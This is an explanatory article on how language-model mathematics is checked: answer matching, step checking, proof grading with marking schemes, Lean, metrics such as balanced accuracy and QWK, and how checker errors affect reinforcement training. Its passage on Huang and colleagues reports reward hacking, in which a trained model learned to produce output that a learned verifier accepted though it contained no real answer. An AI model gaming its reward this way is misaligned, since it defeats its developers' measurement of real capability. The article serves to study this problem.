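# Checking mathematics with language models: final answers, single steps, whole proofs and Lean

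## Four ways to check a mathematical solution, and how checkers are scored

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, now write a lot of mathematics, from answers to school exercises to proofs of olympiad problems and research results. People can check whether this mathematics is right, but they are slow. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) required more than 500 hours of human labour to mark 200 solutions to competition problems, an average of more than two and a half hours each. Researchers therefore use automatic checks to measure models and to choose among several attempts at one problem. Developers also train models by rewarding output that passes these checks, so a check that accepts bad mathematics rewards a model for producing it.

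A verifier judges a mathematical solution. It can be a program, a language model, a person, or a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. Verifiers have four main tasks, and one easy problem can show how much these tasks differ.

### One problem, four verdicts

The problem is to find the least value of x + 1/x for x > 0. Here is a solution in six steps, with the count starting at 0:

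- Step 0. At x = 1 the value is 2.
- Step 1. At x = 2 the value is 5/2.
- Step 2. At x = 1/2 the value is 5/2.
- Step 3. At x = 3 the value is 10/3.
- Step 4. The smallest of these values is 2, so x + 1/x is at least 2 for every x > 0.
- Step 5. The least value is 2.

The answer is correct, but only by luck. Testing the same four numbers on x + 2/x gives a smallest value of 3, but the true minimum is 2√2, about 2.83, at x = √2.

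| Task | The verifier receives | The verifier returns | Result for this solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The final answer and the known correct one (the answer key) | Match or no match | Match |
| Step check | The problem and the numbered steps | The number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none | 4 |
| Proof grading | The problem and the written proof, sometimes with a model solution and a list of points to award | A mark, usually from 0 to 7 | 0 or 1 |
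| Lean check | A formal statement and a formal proof | Acceptance, or a list of errors | No acceptance while step 4 lacks a proof |

This fault is common. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) lists two versions of it among the errors found in model solutions to olympiad problems. One is proof by example, which draws a general conclusion from a few instances, and the other is solution by trial and error, which offers a guess without a reason for excluding the alternatives. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example almost identical to the one above, but with three variables instead of one. The response tries two sets of values, gets 1 and 2, and declares 1 the minimum. In the same paper, a language model prompted to check only for this fault flagged an average of 59.7% of solutions across the 29 models tested.

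An answer check cannot catch it, because the check ignores steps 0 to 4. The check of Sheng and colleagues extracts the final answer from the response and tests whether it equals the key, counting 3/2 and 1.5 as equal. Here the answer and the key are both 2, so the solution passes.

A step checker has more of the solution to examine. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets the task in the form shown in the table. Steps 0 to 3 are sound arithmetic. Step 4 is harder to judge because its inequality is true, and its only fault is the word "so", which claims an inference that the earlier steps don't support. *ProcessBench* covers such cases by counting invalid deductions and missing justifications as errors, alongside miscalculations and misused concepts. It asks only for the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution has x = 2 where it should have x =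 3, correct algebra on the wrong number is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Pandit and colleagues mark every step that rests on a mistake as a mistake. Verifiers do miss unsupported inferences like the one in step 4. In one olympiad solution that Pandit and colleagues examined, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human annotators objected, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, acting as verifier, accepted the step.

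A proof grader judges the argument as a whole. Besides the problem and the proof, it may receive a reference solution (a correct worked solution) and a marking scheme, which lists the points a proof can earn or lose. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print such a scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It divides seven points among four checkpoints, caps the score for proofs with particular gaps, and lists things that earn nothing, including "specific examples only". By that rule, the solution above gets 0. A more lenient scheme might allow 1 point for step 0, since any full proof has to show that the value 2 occurs. The correct final answer should not raise the score. The grading prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) forbids the grader to accept a correct final answer in place of checking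 the argument.

The marks have no fixed meaning. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines four for its grader: 7 for a complete and rigorous solution, 6 for a nearly complete one with minor slips, 1 for substantial progress of a kind specified in the guidelines, and 0 for anything else. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) uses all eight marks from 0 to 7 and gives a 4 for substantial progress.

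Lean, the proof assistant most relevant here, works on a statement and a proof written in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every inference in the proof. In Lean, the four trial values become four small theorems, each about one number, and no number of such theorems proves the statement for every positive x. An author can write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, but *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) classes any proof that contains one as incomplete.

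The missing part starts from the fact that a square is never negative, so (x − 1)² ≥ 0, which expands to x² + 1 ≥ 2x. Dividing by x, which is positive, gives x + 1/x ≥ 2. The two sides are equal at x = 1, so 2 is the least value. With this part added, the solution passes the answer check, has no wrong step and earns full marks. Once someone has translated it into Lean, the kernel can accept it too.

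### Scoring the verifier

Researchers test a verifier on solutions that experts have already marked. When the verdict is either accept or reject, two rates measure the verifier's performance. The true acceptance rate (TPR, from "true positive rate") is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts. The true rejection rate (TNR, from "true negative rate") is the share of incorrect items that it rejects. Accepting an incorrect item is called a false acceptance.

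Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, weights the two rates (TPR and TNR) by how many correct and incorrect items the test set contains, so it can be nearly meaningless. If 90 of 100 proofs are wrong, a grader that rejects everything scores 90%. Two other measures weight the rates equally, regardless of the mix of items. Balanced accuracy is their arithmetic mean, (TPR + TNR)/2. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × TPR × TNR/(TPR + TNR), which drops towards zero when either rate does.

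| Grader, on 10 correct and 90 wrong proofs | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Accepts 8 correct and 18 wrong proofs | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A verifier that always gives the more common verdict can score higher on accuracy than one that actually checks the solutions. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score a verifier would get by always giving that verdict. If 10% of candidate solutions are wrong, a verifier must be more than 90% accurate to earn any credit.

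Accuracy can also mislead people who compare two real verifiers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 model responses, 8.3% of which contained one. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%. The second still had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the harmless responses, which were the majority. The first had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%.

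Their argument for balanced accuracy is that it determines how much an imperfect verifier shrinks the measured difference between models. If a share x of a model's proofs is correct, the verifier will mark a share TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x) as correct. The difference between two models is therefore multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For example, the second grader in the table has a J of 0.6. If two models prove 10% and 30% of a set of problems, this grader will report 26% and 38%, which preserves their order but reduces the gap from 20 points to 12.

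That is a reason to use balanced accuracy for ranking models. Someone who wants to rely on the accepted proofs needs to know the grader's precision, which is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. The second grader accepts 26 proofs, of which 18 are wrong, so its precision is only 31% even though its balanced accuracy is 80%.

Balanced F1 exposes verifiers that judge correct steps much better than wrong ones, or the reverse. When Pandit and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge single steps, it reached a balanced accuracy of 56% but a balanced F1 of only 25%. Those two figures imply that it judged about 98% of one kind of step correctly and about 14% of the other. The pattern across their weaker verifiers, which accept nearly every step whether it is correct or wrong, shows that the 98% is for correct steps. Zheng and colleagues call the same harmonic mean "F1", which usually refers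 to a different score built from precision.

However scores are averaged, a checker can do well without checking the mathematics if superficial features of the test set predict which proofs are correct. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". On a public set of 292 expert-marked proofs, this rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 or the small open model Qwen3-8B. It worked because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, whose proofs were more often correct, tend to separate sections with hyphens. To address this, they used a second test set with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers for each problem, so that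 guessing from the topic gives no advantage.

Marks from 0 to 7 need a score that treats a near miss differently from a gross error. The usual choice is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Each disagreement gets a weight equal to its square divided by 49, so that a miss by one point costs 1/49 and a miss by seven costs 1. Then

QWK = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance),

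where "by chance" means that the two graders keep their own habits, each giving every mark as often as before, but without regard to the proof in front of them. Perfect agreement gives 1. A grader that always awards the same mark gets exactly 0, because its observed and expected disagreement coincide.

Simpler measures can reward a grader that gives every proof the same mark. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark olympiad solutions without any reference, and 32% of its marks fell within one point of the human ones. Always giving the most common mark would have put 56% within one point. The model's QWK was 0.36, which is low but above zero, so its marks did carry some information about the proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues also note that when almost all proofs deserve the same mark, two graders who nearly always agree can still get a low QWK, because chance agreement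 is already high. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a QWK of 0.70 as acceptable for automated scoring in education, and its two expert annotators agreed with each other at 0.76.

### Why checking should be easier than producing

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges solutions and how well it produces them, on the same problems. Most researchers expect models to be better at judging, because producing a solution requires search. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a solver has to find a whole sequence of deductions that holds together, while a checker only has to test the sequence on the page. In the example, the solver must think of squaring x − 1, which nothing in the problem suggests, but confirming that the idea works takes only three lines.

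*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that anyone with a verifier also has a slow solver, because they can propose candidates and test each one until something passes. The two abilities then differ in the computation the search requires. Whether a clever method can always avoid that computation is the P versus NP question, which is still open, so Davidson and colleagues overstate when they invoke it to call generation "provably harder" for many problems. The argument also assumes an exact verifier. With a fallible one, the search may return a candidate that passes but is incorrect.

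The gap in difficulty between solving and checking may be smaller in mathematics than the search argument implies. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) observes that when a question has a single correct answer, a solver can check any proposal by solving the problem and comparing. When many responses are correct, producing one can even be easier than checking one, because a single safe example is enough, while a verifier must judge any borderline case it is given. Proofs belong to this second group, since a grader who knows the argument from (x − 1)² ≥ 0 still has to think afresh about a proof that uses calculus. Mahdavi and colleagues note in *RefGrader* that a model able to solve a problem one way may be unable to give fair partial credit to an attempt that takes another approach. Checking can be hard for people too. Zheng and colleagues' annotators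 had doctoral-level training and only had to find errors in finished solutions, yet they hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem, until the organisers gave them reference solutions.

### Scores that do not compare

A model's scores for finding wrong steps and for grading proofs do not by themselves show which task it does better. Pandit and colleagues ran three tasks on the same 200 solutions, and the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 86.5% for judging each step, 89.7% for judging whether a whole solution was free of error, and 70.6% for naming the first wrong step. Much of this spread comes from the scoring rules, since a verifier that rejects a bad solution for the wrong reason gets credit in the whole-solution task but not when it must name the step.

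The scores expected from chance also differ. These solutions average about nine steps, so a random choice among the possible outputs would be right about one time in ten. A verifier that always returned −1 would score 50% on balanced accuracy and 0 on balanced F1. Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50% on both scores, which fits a yes-or-no verdict better than the choice of a step.

Even on the same task, a checker's score depends heavily on the problems used. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score solution steps, reached a balanced F1 of 78.3% at finding the first error on ProcessBench. On Hard2Verify, which has harder and more recent problems, it reached 37.3%.

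Giving a verifier a reference solution and a marking scheme can matter more than the choice of model. Ma and colleagues measured how far graders' marks were from those of experts. With both aids, OpenAI's o3 was off by 0.96 points on average and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.36. Without either, the errors rose to 1.68 and 2.84, so DeepSeek-R1 with the aids was closer to the experts than o3 without them. In 2026, Ospanov and colleagues found a similar dependence in newer models, using 48 solutions into which they had deliberately inserted errors. The best QWK was below 0.70 with both aids and no higher than 0.53 with neither.

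## Checking a final answer

Checking a final answer is easier than the other three tasks because the verifier only has to compare it with an answer key. Ordinary programs can make most of these comparisons, but they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Language models handle unfamiliar forms better but make other errors.

### From response to verdict

A checker works in up to four stages. It first extracts the final answer, usually from a box that developers ask models to put it in. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, units and typesetting commands and parsing the rest as a mathematical expression. Next, it compares the result with the answer key. The crudest method compares the two character by character. A numerical comparison, usually within some tolerance, also accepts 0.5 for 1/2, and a computer algebra program can expand n(n + 1)/2 and find that it equals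 n²/2 + n/2. If the answers still don't match, the checker can pass both to a language model.

Each stage can go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. It also cites an audit of widely used mathematics checkers. The auditors rewrote answer keys in provably equal forms and ran four checker configurations on them. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. The auditors also found that one checker compares numbers too loosely, accepting an answer that is off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or more.

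*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) includes real cases with the verdicts of several checkers. The checkers below are two rule-based programs and OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge. The rule-based programs are a strict checker that comes with verl, a library for training models, and Math-Verify, from Hugging Face.

| Answer key | Response | Strict verl checker | Math-Verify | o3 |
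|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 2x | The same equation, in a box | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| (1, 7, 103, 105), (3, 5, 101, 107) | The same two lists in reverse order, each in its own box | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| f(x) = ax + b, for any integer b and any positive integer a with mho(a) = 0 | f(n) = cn + d, where c has no prime factor above 10¹⁰⁰ and d is any integer | Reject | Reject | Accept |

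The first answer was rejected only because of its formatting. In the second case the order of the lists doesn't matter, but a program needs the information that the question asks for a set. The third case is harder because the letters differ and mho is a function defined in the problem, so a checker needs the problem text to match the two conditions. The response also omits the word "positive", and whether that matters depends on the problem too. But a flexible checker can also accept wrong answers. In another of the cases, o3 accepted an answer that gave only part of the required set, which all the rule-based checkers rejected.

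### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured these errors on problems that developers use for training. They collected two model responses to each of 4,000 problems, 1,000 from each of four mathematical datasets. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing their answers with the key. To check the labels, two people marked 1,000 examples by hand. Their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

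Huang and colleagues then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses from the strongest of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When a rule accepted an answer, it was right at least 98% of the time. The true acceptance rates were lower, especially on WebInstruct-Verified, a fifth dataset with questions from physics, finance and other fields:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
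|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (mostly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems, which only the strong models solve and whose answers take more complicated forms. A benchmark that uses rule-based checkers will therefore tend to understate the lead of the best models.

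The choice of checking program matters even more when the problems are chosen for awkward answers. Tao and colleagues collected 750 responses to 250 such problems. The strict verl checker accepted 10.1% of the correct answers, Math-Verify accepted 38.6%, and a less strict verl checker accepted 68.4% without accepting any wrong ones.

### Letting a model compare

A language model can replace the rules altogether. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* describes such a grader for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. The grader is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to extract the final answer, ignore the reasoning that led to it, and try to prove the answer equal to the key before declaring them different. Incomplete answers count as wrong, as do responses with no clear final answer.

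The grader agreed with human experts on 791 (98.9%) of 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. It rejected 8 of the 525 correct answers (1.5%) and accepted 1 of the 275 wrong ones (0.4%).

Most of those comparisons were probably easy. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, Principia VerifyBench, from graduate-level problems whose answers are objects such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. They sampled 200 answers on which o3 and Math-Verify disagreed, half accepted only by o3 and half only by Math-Verify. Two people then judged each answer independently, and the 168 on which they agreed became the benchmark.

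| Verifier | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% |
| o3 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained for this task) | 91.7% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B (trained for this task) | 82.7% |
| Math-Verify | 6.0% |

The last figure comes only from items on which o3 and Math-Verify disagree. Exactly one of them is right on each item, so o3's score of 94% means Math-Verify scores 6%. The figure is therefore not an error rate for ordinary use.

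The benchmark shows that rules can accept wrong answers when the answers are complicated, which the data of Huang and colleagues did not reveal. The precision and recall that Aggarwal and colleagues report for Math-Verify imply that it accepted 93 of the 168 answers, 88 of which the human judges found to be wrong. The sample leaves out every case on which the two checkers agree, so it cannot show how common such false acceptances are. But a common design, which Huang and colleagues also used, consults a model only when the rules reject an answer, so it would accept all 88 of these wrong answers.

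### What checker errors do to training

Developers often train a model by having it attempt each problem several times. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the average of their group. An imperfect checker shrinks the average gap in reward between correct and wrong attempts, just as it shrinks the measured gap between two models. The factor is again Youden's J, here written in terms of errors:

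J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate).

Subtracting the group average cancels the reward that correct and wrong attempts have in common, so, as Gupta and Joshi explain, the remaining signal is the true signal multiplied by J.

If a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones, roughly the string-matching checker's average rejection rate on the four mathematical datasets, a correct attempt receives an average reward of 0.86 and a wrong one 0.02, so J is 0.84. When half the attempts in a group are correct, the group's average reward is 0.44. A correct attempt's reward is then 0.42 above the group's average, compared with 0.50 under a perfect checker. Many training methods also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which rescales this difference.

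The formula predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and learning in the wrong direction when it is negative. Experiments partly support this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduced J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though J was 0.4.

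J also gives equal weight to false rejections and false acceptances, though they have somewhat different effects. In an experiment on code generation with J held at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

A larger weakness is that the formula assumes every correct attempt is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong one equally likely to be accepted, whereas real errors cluster. If a problem's answer key has an unusual form, the rules may reject every correct attempt at it. All the attempts then earn 0, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. False acceptances can also cluster around some feature of the output, and a model that happens to produce this feature will earn rewards for producing it more often.

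Huang and colleagues observed the second kind of clustering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with several checkers and tested the resulting models on six mathematical benchmarks. With Math-Verify alone, the average score reached 55.0. When a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the score rose to 57.3 and training took about a quarter longer.

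They then trained that small model to check answers. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its true acceptance rate rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Despite these gains, it did worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 training iterations, the rewards it gave surged, while GPT-4o, which judged samples of the trained model's output throughout, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The model being trained had learned to produce output that the verifier accepted even though it contained no real answer. The best version from this run scored 55.6, hardly above the rules alone, and the scores of later versions collapsed. On Skywork-OR1, the best score was 55.5 with the same verifier and 58.7 with the rules.

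The verifier had scored well when tested on honest attempts at problems, but training had moved the model away from making such attempts. In another run, Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's until the end. They argue that a verifier's written reasoning gives the model being trained more to manipulate, but a single run with one such verifier is weak evidence for a general rule.

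How much the checker matters also depends on the form of the answers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which started with an average score of 13.3 over their benchmarks, on two datasets with three checkers each:

| Checker used in training | DeepScaleR (mostly numerical answers) | Principia Collection (complicated answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 29.9 | 9.5 |
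| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On numerical answers, the three are nearly equal. On complicated answers, general-verifier left the model worse than it started. It had helped in experiments by Huang and colleagues, but there it ran after a rule-based filter and mostly checked simpler answers. Random errors with a positive J should slow learning without reversing it, so the model probably learned to exploit this verifier's errors. The result is consistent with a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it started and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

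### Judging an answer without a key

Without an answer key, a verifier has to work out whether an answer is right. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted 2,347 mathematical problems from eight benchmarks, then judged responses from all 15 models. The verifier was given the problem and the full response, and wrote out its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers scored the verdicts using answer keys that the verifiers did not have. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

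The verifiers rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder, but their success at rejecting wrong answers followed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi report that the false rejection rate in this study was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The verifiers' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answers to hard problems were often wrong. An error of this kind appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

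The solver's strength mainly affected how often wrong answers were rejected. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its J would have been only 0.17. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models contradict themselves and make visible slips, while strong models make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the drop, because a strong model makes fewer real errors, so a larger share of its answers marked wrong will be cases where the key is wrong.

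A verifier that solves more problems is generally a better judge, but how much better depends on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solving ability. On hard problems it levelled off near 65% (a J of 0.30), so replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o helped very little. The main patterns also held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. All these models are now old, and current ones easily solve many problems that were hard for them. The percentages will have changed more than the reasons for the errors, since a newer verifier must also judge the more convincing mistakes of newer solvers.

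When a problem has no answer key, the developer can sample many answers and treat the most common as correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the keys made this way were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The reward can be right despite a wrong key because most wrong answers don't match that key either. For example, if the most common answer is 7 and the true answer is 9, an attempt that gives 12 is still correctly given a reward of 0.

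This protection weakens as the model grows more consistent and its wrong answers start to match. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 iterations, while the rewards kept rising.

Voting is safer when a strong model makes the answer keys once, before training begins. Aggarwal and colleagues built the Principia Collection this way. GPT-OSS-120B answered each problem eight times, and they kept a problem only if at least five answers were equivalent. The training behind the rise from 13.3 to 31.8 used those keys.

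### How much of the score belongs to the key

Gemini 2.5 Pro is both the grader for IMO-AnswerBench and one of the models tested on it. Its grading agreed with the experts' 98.9% of the time, but that depended on having an answer key from someone else. It solved 68.2% of the problems itself, so if it had written the key, nearly a third of the answers would have been wrong, and skill at comparing answers could not have made up for that.

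The results on Principia VerifyBench support the same conclusion. When given the answer key, Qwen3-4B agreed with the human judges almost as often as o3 did, 92.3% against 94.0%. The two models differ much more when they have to solve the problems themselves. On PrincipiaBench, the problem set that test was drawn from, o3 solves 63%, while Qwen3-4B solves 41% even when it reasons at length.

Tao and colleagues came closest to a direct test by running checkers with and without a key on the same 750 responses. The more forgiving verl program, which had the key, accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.68. At its best threshold, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions without a key, accepted 84.2% of the correct answers and 33.5% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.51. The program thus beat the specialised model, even though it can only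 manipulate symbols and the problems were picked because their answers give such programs trouble. A cleaner experiment would give one grader the same responses twice, once with the key and once without it.

A language model improves on rule-based checking by recognising correct answers that the rules misread. Judging by what Math-Verify missed, this raises the share of correct answers accepted by about 5 percentage points on MATH and 12 on Skywork-OR1. On WebInstruct-Verified, the gain is up to half of all correct answers.

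The 98.9% is also partly due to how the problems were prepared. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* describes rewriting olympiad questions so that the answers would be easy to compare. One problem originally asked for every possible list of 2,025 integers. The new version asks for the sum of the list, so the answer key is a single number, 4151879777. Geometry questions specify that the answer be in degrees. Another problem originally asked whether a certain positive integer exists, which a model could answer by guessing "yes". The new version asks for the smallest such integer, which is 3. A model could still guess that, but it is less likely to.

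## What a correct answer leaves unchecked

An answer check can give full credit to an incomplete solution. Boye and Moëll (2025), in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, asked eight models whether the edges of a cube can be numbered 1 to 12 so that the four edges of every face have the same sum, and if so, what that sum is. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the six face sums add up to 2 × 78 = 156, and each must be 26. That is the correct answer, but the argument only rules out every other sum. A full solution must also give a numbering that works. Seven of the models reached 26, and only OpenAI's o3-mini completed the solution.

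This was one of 50 word problems. Of the 211 responses with a correct answer, 21 (10%) had a faulty solution.

### How wrong reasoning reaches a right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied correct answers from a small model that they had trained with rewards for final answers alone. Their annotators found six kinds of fault:

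| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, sees that n² + n is even, and concludes that it always is |
| An error that does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x |
| An unchecked condition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 |
| An unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area |
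| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| A "miracle step" | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused work that does not lead to it |

These faults vary in seriousness. One extra line can repair the division by x, but a miracle step leaves no argument to repair. Any figure for "invalid reasoning" therefore depends on how strict the judge is.

The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning also depends on how difficult the problems are. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that 8% of the correct answers Google's Minerva gave on the MATH problems rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning. The share was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, though these figures are rough because each level had only 20 questions. It was also about 30% on problems that Minerva answered correctly in only one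 of 256 attempts.

Stronger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 questions for which their small model's reasoning had been faulty every time it answered correctly. The reasoning was faulty in 12 of 25 correct answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 of 29 from GPT-5. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, because these questions were chosen to provoke such faults.

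### Inequality proofs turned into questions

Sheng and colleagues found a much larger difference in June 2025 with IneqMath, their set of olympiad-level inequalities. A request to prove an inequality has no short answer, so they removed part of the statement and asked for it. For example, the task of proving a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive a and b can become either of two questions:

- **Bound:** what is the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds?
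- **Relation:** which sign belongs between a + b and 2√(ab)? The options are ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above".

The test set has 96 bound questions and 104 relation questions, all newly written by olympiad medallists to keep them out of the models' training data.

As with x + 1/x, trying a single case can give the right answer without a proof. At a = b = 1, the left side is 2 and √(ab) is 1, so C cannot be larger than 2.

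Sheng and colleagues therefore added four step judges, each a language model that checks for one kind of fault. The toy-case judge checks for general conclusions drawn from particular values, and the logical-gap judge checks for skipped steps and unsupported claims. The approximation judge flags approximations used where the argument needs an exact value, such as 1.414 for √2. The computation judge turns the arithmetic into Python code and runs it. A solution counts towards overall accuracy only if its answer is correct and all four judges pass it.

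On 80 solutions that people had labelled, the computation judge was right 71% of the time and the other three judges 91% to 96%. The computation judge's mistakes cannot explain the low overall scores, because it rejected only 6.8% of test solutions on average, while the logical-gap judge rejected 85.0%.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid steps | Share of correct answers with valid steps |
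|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

The reasoning models in this table could write at most 10,000 tokens (word fragments), which lowered some models' accuracy. With a higher limit, o3's overall accuracy rose to about 31%, but o1's was 8.0% with a limit of either 5,000 or 40,000 tokens.

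Larger models gave more correct answers, but their overall accuracy was hardly better. Qwen2.5-72B answered 42.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B, a tenth of its size, answered 35.0%. Their overall accuracies were 2.5% and 3.0%, or five and six problems out of 200. With scores this close to zero, the test could easily miss a modest benefit from size. The newer models o3 and o4-mini did better, so models were still improving despite the flat trend with size.

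### Full proofs at the 2025 olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested proof writing directly. In March 2025 they gave models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release, and later extended the test to 11 models. Each model attempted every problem four times. The four graders had all belonged to a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two graders marked each solution out of 7, using marking schemes the researchers wrote because the contest publishes none.

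The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average of 12.6 points out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0. Scores rose quickly after that. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, and the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

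The 2025 scores were surprising because some of these models had done very well in contests that check only answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites a score of 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the USAMO, o4-mini scored 8.0 points, or 19%. The USAMO is also harder, so the need for proofs explains only part of the difference.

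For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first serious error under one of four headings:

- **Logic:** a fallacy or an unjustified leap.
- **Assumption:** a claim that the model had not proved or that was false.
- **Creativity:** a strategy that could not work.
- **Algebra or arithmetic:** a miscalculation that broke the argument.

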